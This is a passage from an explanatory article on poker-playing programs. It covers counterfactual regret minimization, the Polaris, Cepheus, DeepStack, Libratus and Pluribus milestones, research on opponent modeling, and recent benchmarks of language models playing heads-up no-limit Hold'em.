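The strategies keep moving back and forth, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which the bettor bluffs with one losing hand in three and the caller calls two bets in three. In a larger game, CFR keeps separate totals for each information set. The regrets are called "counterfactual" because CFR weights each one by how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to lead to that set if the player does everything possible to reach it.

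CFR needs memory proportional to the number of information sets, whereas efficient linear programming needs memory proportional to its square. Zinkevich and colleagues could use CFR to solve abstractions with up to 10^12 states, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle.

### Polaris against professionals

The group used CFR to build Polaris, a program containing several strategies. The group had found that a strategy designed to beat one opponent could lose badly to another, so it wanted Polaris to choose among strategies during a match.

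In July 2007, Polaris played Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver in four "duplicate" matches of 500 hands. One copy of Polaris played Laak while another played Eslami in a separate room, with the same cards but the seats reversed, so each side got the good hands once. Polaris tied the first match, won the second and lost the last two. It used a fixed approximation of equilibrium in three of the matches. In the other, which it lost, it tried to learn which of several styles to use.

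A stronger version of Polaris played six professionals in July 2008, mostly in Las Vegas. Johanson's *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016) lists five component strategies for this version, which was also better at learning which one to use. Polaris won three duplicate matches, lost two and tied one, and finished 195 big blinds ahead over 6,000 hands. Johanson calls this the first computer victory over professionals in a meaningful poker match.

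Polaris won narrowly in 2008, by about 0.03 sb/g, since a big blind equals a small bet in limit Hold'em. With ordinary dealing and a standard deviation of 5 big blinds a hand, luck alone would typically move the total by about 390 big blinds. Duplicate dealing reduces the effect of luck, and in a match between two of Alberta's own programs it cut the number of games needed for a confident result by a factor of about eight. A similar reduction here would still leave a standard error of around 135 big blinds, so the 2008 result is encouraging but not conclusive.

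### Cepheus

In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit Hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, used the full game with no buckets. After they removed symmetric duplicates, the game still had 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, about a thousand times more than anyone had solved before.

They used a variant of CFR called CFR+, which co-author Oskari Tammelin invented. It resets negative regret totals to zero, so the program can play a previously bad action again as soon as it proves useful. In the small game above, the total for checking would be 0 instead of −0.25 after the first round, and 1 instead of 0.75 after the second. CFR+ also goes through the whole game tree in every round, while most versions of CFR sample parts of it.

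Storing the numbers would have taken 262 terabytes, but Bowling and colleagues compressed them to about 11. They split the game into 110,565 parts and ran the computation on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. After 1,579 passes through the game, each taking about an hour, Cepheus had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g). This is the average amount it would lose to an opponent who played perfectly against it. The computation took 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years of work for a single core.

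"Weakly solved" means having a strategy that secures at least the value of the game from the opening deal. Bowling and colleagues added "essentially" because Cepheus is very slightly beatable. They imagined someone playing the best possible counter-strategy for 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of 5,000 mbb per hand, the smallest loss that such a player could detect with 95% confidence is

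1.64 × 5,000 / √61,320,000 ≈ 1.05 mbb/g.

Cepheus is just below that. The solution also showed that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. As dealer, Cepheus follows conventional wisdom by almost always raising or folding on its first turn instead of calling. In the other seat, it plays more hands than most people do.

The solution does not show how to win the most from a particular opponent. Co-author Neil Burch told Card Player, "It's a fixed strategy, so it doesn't adapt to the opponent." Other equilibrium strategies may exist that play some hands differently.

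Bowling and colleagues used Cepheus to test earlier programs. The table shows how much each would lose to a perfect counter-strategy and how much it actually lost to Cepheus. (Hyperborean was Alberta's entry in an annual computer poker competition, and CFR-BR was its best approximation of equilibrium before Cepheus.)

| Program | Loss to a perfect counter-strategy (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
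|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 (2003) | not calculated | 74.9 ± 23.7 |
| Polaris (2007) | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Polaris (2008) | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean (2009) | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than Polaris had but was almost twice as exploitable. Winning matches is therefore poor evidence that a program is close to equilibrium.

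The results partly support Billings's prediction that equilibrium play would win slowly. Cepheus won 170 mbb/g over about 3.6 million hands against people on its website. To test it against the better players, Bowling and colleagues ranked regular visitors on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/g, more than the 50 that professionals commonly aim to win from weaker opponents. But few of these visitors were likely to be as good as the professionals Polaris had played.

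Cepheus won only 22 mbb/g against the 2008 version of Polaris. Confirming an advantage that small would take nearly 200,000 hands with ordinary dealing. A perfect counter-strategy to Polaris would have won more than ten times as much.

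## No-limit poker, six players and language models

Cepheus solved limit poker, but no-limit poker is a far larger game because players choose their bet sizes. Researchers usually give each player 20,000 chips and set the big blind at 100. The first player can then raise to any whole number from 200 to 20,000, which is 19,801 choices where limit poker offers one. There are about 97 million possible combinations of that raise and the opponent's re-raise. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) put heads-up no-limit Hold'em at more than 10^160 decision points in *DeepStack*, compared with just under 10^14 for the limit game.

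At first, programs used abstraction to reduce those 10^160 situations to about 10^14. They considered only a few bet sizes and rounded any other bet to one of them. A program prepared for bets of 100 and 200 had to treat a bet of 150 as one or the other, although the best reply to 150 might differ from the best reply to either. In 2015 one such program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), the usual measure for no-limit poker. One bb/100 equals 10 mbb/g, so the 50 mbb/g that professionals aim for is 5 bb/100.

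Rounding and grouping also left programs with large weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. Moravčík and colleagues report a test of four abstraction-based programs, including top entries from the 2016 computer competition. An opponent with full knowledge of their strategies could win more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands from each, while a player who folds every hand loses only 75.

### Solving the rest of a hand during play

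One possible remedy is to use a rough strategy early in the hand and work out the rest in detail once less of the game remains. This approach is safe in chess but not in poker. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a coin game to show why.

A coin lands heads or tails, and only its owner sees which. The owner can sell the coin or play. If the owner plays, a guesser names a side, and the owner loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. A coin showing heads sells for $0.50, while the owner of a coin showing tails has to pay $0.50 to get rid of it. If the guesser says "heads" with probability h, an owner who plays with heads earns on average

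(1 − h) − h = 1 − 2h.

The guesser should reduce this to the sale price of $0.50, so h should be 1/4. An owner with tails then loses an average of $0.50 whether they sell or play, and both players break even over many games. The owner would make an average of $0.25 a game if the guesser always guessed tails, and $0.75 if the guesser always guessed heads.

Swapping the two sale prices leaves the rules of the guessing unchanged, but the guesser should then say "heads" three times in four. The best guessing strategy therefore depends on an offer that the owner has already turned down.

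A program that solves only the rest of a poker hand must assume which cards the opponent would have played this way so far. It can base that assumption on its own rough strategy, but an opponent who plays differently can then exploit it. Brown and Sandholm call this "unsafe" solving. "Safe" solving gives the opponent an imaginary choice, before the rest of the hand begins, between playing on and accepting what their cards were worth under the rough strategy. The program then looks for a strategy that makes playing on no better than accepting, whatever cards the opponent holds.

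In their Libratus paper, Brown and Sandholm (2017) tested unsafe and safe solving on three small poker games. Unsafe solving cut exploitability from 9.1 to 0.6 bb/100 in one game but raised it from 4.1 to 39.7 in another. Safe solving cut it to less than a quarter of its original level in all three.

### DeepStack

Researchers in Alberta and Prague built DeepStack, which never computes a complete strategy in advance. Each time it has to act, it solves the game again from that point, carrying forward only two lists. One gives the probability that it would have reached this point with each hand it could hold, and the other gives a value for each hand the opponent could hold. The second list supplies the amounts for the imaginary choice, so DeepStack doesn't need to estimate what the opponent has.

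Early in a hand, solving to the end would take far too long, so DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and estimates the value of what follows. A single value for each position is not enough. Brown and colleagues show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three choices are worth zero. A program that looks one move ahead therefore cannot use these values to choose the 40-40-20 mix over playing rock every time, which an opponent could easily exploit.

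DeepStack uses a neural network that takes in the pot, the public cards and the probability of each hand for both players. It outputs a value for every hand, which changes with those probabilities. The researchers trained the main networks on 10 million random situations on the turn and 1 million on the flop. DeepStack considered only two or three bet sizes plus all-in, so it could solve each decision in under five seconds on one graphics card.

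In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack online. DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, more than four standard errors above zero. Moravčík and colleagues then applied AIVAT, a method similar in purpose to DIVAT, which uses estimated hand values to correct for luck in the cards and in the program's own random choices. This cut the standard deviation by 85%, so a match needs about a fortieth as many hands for the same precision. The corrected margin was 48.6 big blinds per 100 hands, more than 20 standard errors above zero.

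Luck therefore does not explain the result, but weak opposition may. The players had described themselves as professionals when they signed up, yet they lost about two-thirds as fast as if they had folded every hand, which is unlikely for experts. Only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands requested. The only prizes, of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, went to the top three, so anyone who fell well behind had little reason to keep trying. Those who finished lost 39.4 bb/100. The best of them lost an estimated 7 bb/100, too little to be statistically significant over 3,000 hands.

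Brown and Sandholm object that these players did not specialize in heads-up no-limit poker, and that DeepStack was never shown to beat the best earlier programs. The kind of test opponent that had exposed flaws in the abstraction-based programs lost more than 35 bb/100 to DeepStack, although a cleverer one might still have found a weakness.

### Libratus

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, played stronger opponents for longer. It started with a "blueprint", a strategy for the whole game that it computed by self-play with a form of CFR. The blueprint treated every hand separately in the first two rounds but sorted the 55 million possible hands on the turn into 2.5 million groups. When a hand reached the turn, Libratus stopped following the blueprint and solved the rest during play, without grouping any cards. If the opponent then bet an unexpected amount, it solved again with that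 exact amount included. In a small test game, this reduced exploitability from 146.5 bb/100 with rounding to 11.9. (Libratus did use unsafe solving once in each hand, on first reaching the turn, because it often works well in practice.)

Solving during play made a large difference. The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner, by 0.8 ± 1.5 bb/100, while the full program beat it by 6.3 ± 2.8 bb/100.

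In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four heads-up specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The four players shared $200,000, and $120,000 of it depended on how well each did compared with the others. Libratus finished ahead of all four, winning 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 7.7, or about 17,600 big blinds in total.

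The match is much better evidence of superhuman play than DeepStack's. Brown and Sandholm point out that their significance test treats the hands as independent, although both sides changed their play during the match. But the test put the probability of a result this large by chance at about 1 in 5,000, so this problem would have to be very serious to change the conclusion. A more important limit is that they measured exploitability only in smaller games. The match shows that four experts could not find a winning approach in 20 days, which is weaker than the guarantee Cepheus has.

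### Pluribus and the six-player game

With six players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees at least breaking even. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on the program Pluribus, explain why with a game in which players pick spots on a ring and try to stay far from one another. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many because the whole pattern can rotate. If three players each follow a different equilibrium, two of them may end up side by side, and their combined choices are then not an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, combining strategies from different equilibria always produces another equilibrium.

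No one knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium for many players, either. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beat experts instead of one that played an equilibrium.

Pluribus first learned a blueprint strategy by playing against copies of itself, starting with random play. CFR is not proven to converge to an equilibrium with six players, but the resulting strategy was strong. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. Pluribus used 12,400 core hours, while Libratus had needed millions.

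After the first betting round, Pluribus usually searched a limited distance ahead for a better strategy than its blueprint. Where the search stopped, each player could choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. An opponent could then exploit an unbalanced strategy, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, by choosing a suitable continuation. Brown and colleagues had already tested this method in a two-player program that ran on a four-core processor. The program lost 1.0 ± 0.8 bb/100 to Baby Tartanian8 with one fixed continuation, but won 0.6 ± 0.5 bb/100 with several.

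Before acting, Pluribus also worked out how it would play every hand it could hold, so its bets revealed less about its cards than Poki's did.

The researchers tested it in two formats, each lasting 10,000 hands, and corrected the results with AIVAT:

| Format | Human players | Pluribus's win rate (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five humans | 13 professionals, in rotation | 4.8 | 2.5 |
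| Five copies of Pluribus, one human | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, 5,000 hands each | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Each of the 15 players had won more than $1 million at poker. Carnegie Mellon University says that Elias held the record for most World Poker Tour titles and that Ferguson had won six World Series of Poker events.

The first format is the more natural test, but its result is less certain. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which tests only whether Pluribus was ahead. The 95% interval, about −0.1 to 9.7 bb/100, just includes zero. The second result is clearer, but the strategies of five copies of one program may fit together better than those of five unrelated players. The copies could not collude deliberately, because Pluribus did not know who it was playing. Ferguson's individual loss of 2.5 bb/100 was also within the range of luck. Together, the two matches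 are good evidence that Pluribus was better than these professionals, though by an uncertain amount.

In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown called multiplayer poker "the final milestone" and said he was moving on.

### How much the winners adapted

The 2002 abstract called opponent modeling essential to high performance, and in 2006 Billings still thought that adapting was the surest way to beat the best players. The three winning programs adapted very little to their opponents. DeepStack used a static strategy, choosing actions at random with probabilities that did not depend on who it was playing. Pluribus also used one fixed strategy against everyone. The humans could adapt. In the five-human format, every player kept the same alias throughout so that the others could study their habits.

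Libratus came closest. Each night it picked three first-round bet sizes, based on how often the humans had used them and how far they were from the sizes in its blueprint, and computed replies to them. The humans' bets thus revealed gaps in its strategy, but most of the replies did not rely on any weakness in the opponent. In a riskier variant, Libratus assumed that the opponent would always use the new size. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this was somewhat exploitative, and Libratus used those replies only if the opponent did choose that size most of the time.

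A program can beat experts without modeling them. Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for leaving out opponent modeling. A program that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent can usually be exploited in return. Outside small games, existing methods also need far more hands than a human does to learn an opponent's habits.

A fixed strategy still earns less than it could from weak players. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, measured the difference in Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards and at most one bet. He generated 100 random opponents and played 3,000 hands against each. The equilibrium strategy best suited to each opponent won an average of 0.173 chips a hand. Three existing modeling methods were winning between 0.537 and 0.557 by the end, close to the 0.576 available to a player who knew the opponent's strategy. Real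 opponents play better than random ones, so the gain against them would be smaller.

However, those methods can fail to learn the strategy of even an opponent who never changes, because they draw a few sample strategies before play and then estimate how well each fits. If the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and the samples play it 50%, 30% and 20%, no mixture of the samples reaches 80%, so the model stays wrong however long the match lasts. Ganzfried's method searches all possible strategies instead, and it reached 0.573. He proved that its model approaches the opponent's true strategy if the program keeps collecting informative hands, but playing the best response to the current model does not ensure that. Vexbot's folding trap was an example of the same problem.

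Opponent modeling may matter more with three or more players, where an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee that a player won't lose on average. Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, tested a program in three-player Kuhn poker that played an equilibrium strategy while it gathered data, then used its models of the opponents to exploit them. It did significantly better than all the other programs, including several that played exact equilibrium strategies. Both results come from tiny games and don't show that the methods would work in six-player Hold'em.

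### Language models at the table

General-purpose language models learn from text, including a great deal of writing about poker, but have no special training in the game. In March 2026, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues tested 14 of them at heads-up no-limit in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a specialist program that approximates equilibrium. The models chose each action from a description of the hand so far, without outside tools. The researchers work for the company that owns GTO Wizard AI and sells poker training built around it, so they benefit commercially if it looks strong.

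GPT-4 lost 136 bb/100, about twice as much as a program that always folded. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16 ± 3 bb/100, the best result of the 14. Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, had lost 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 to the same opponent. A general model had thus reached roughly the same loss rate as a program built only for poker, though this doesn't show that GPT-5.3 would beat Slumbot. Playing 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 cost $1,915, or 13 times the computing cost of Pluribus's blueprint.

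Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 confused suited and unsuited hands about 2% of the time. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four, with two more fours on the board, but wrote that it had king-queen and no pair.

Their system, PokerSkill, does much of this work in ordinary code. The code classifies the player's hand, the public cards and the betting, then retrieves advice that human experts wrote for that situation. It also limits how many bets the language model may make or call with a hand of a given strength. The model chooses among the remaining actions. The table shows results against GTO Wizard AI from tests of at least 5,000 hands, with standard errors.

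| Player | Ordinary prompt (bb/100) | With PokerSkill (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Rules without a language model | n/a | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

GPT-5.5 and the rules each lost 13.2 alone, and less than half that together. Poki's programmers had struggled because hand-written rules could not cover every case, and a language model seems to help where the rules leave several options open. How much it helps is unclear, because the program tested without a language model took the first action the rules allowed, and a better way of choosing might have narrowed the gap. The system does not use equilibrium programs during play, but the experts had learned from them.

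These loss rates probably understate how much a good opponent could win from the models. Facing an opening raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised with only its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so a re-raise revealed that its hand was very strong. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so it could not take full advantage of this. Provost and colleagues want to add opponent modeling to the benchmark so that it can exploit such patterns.
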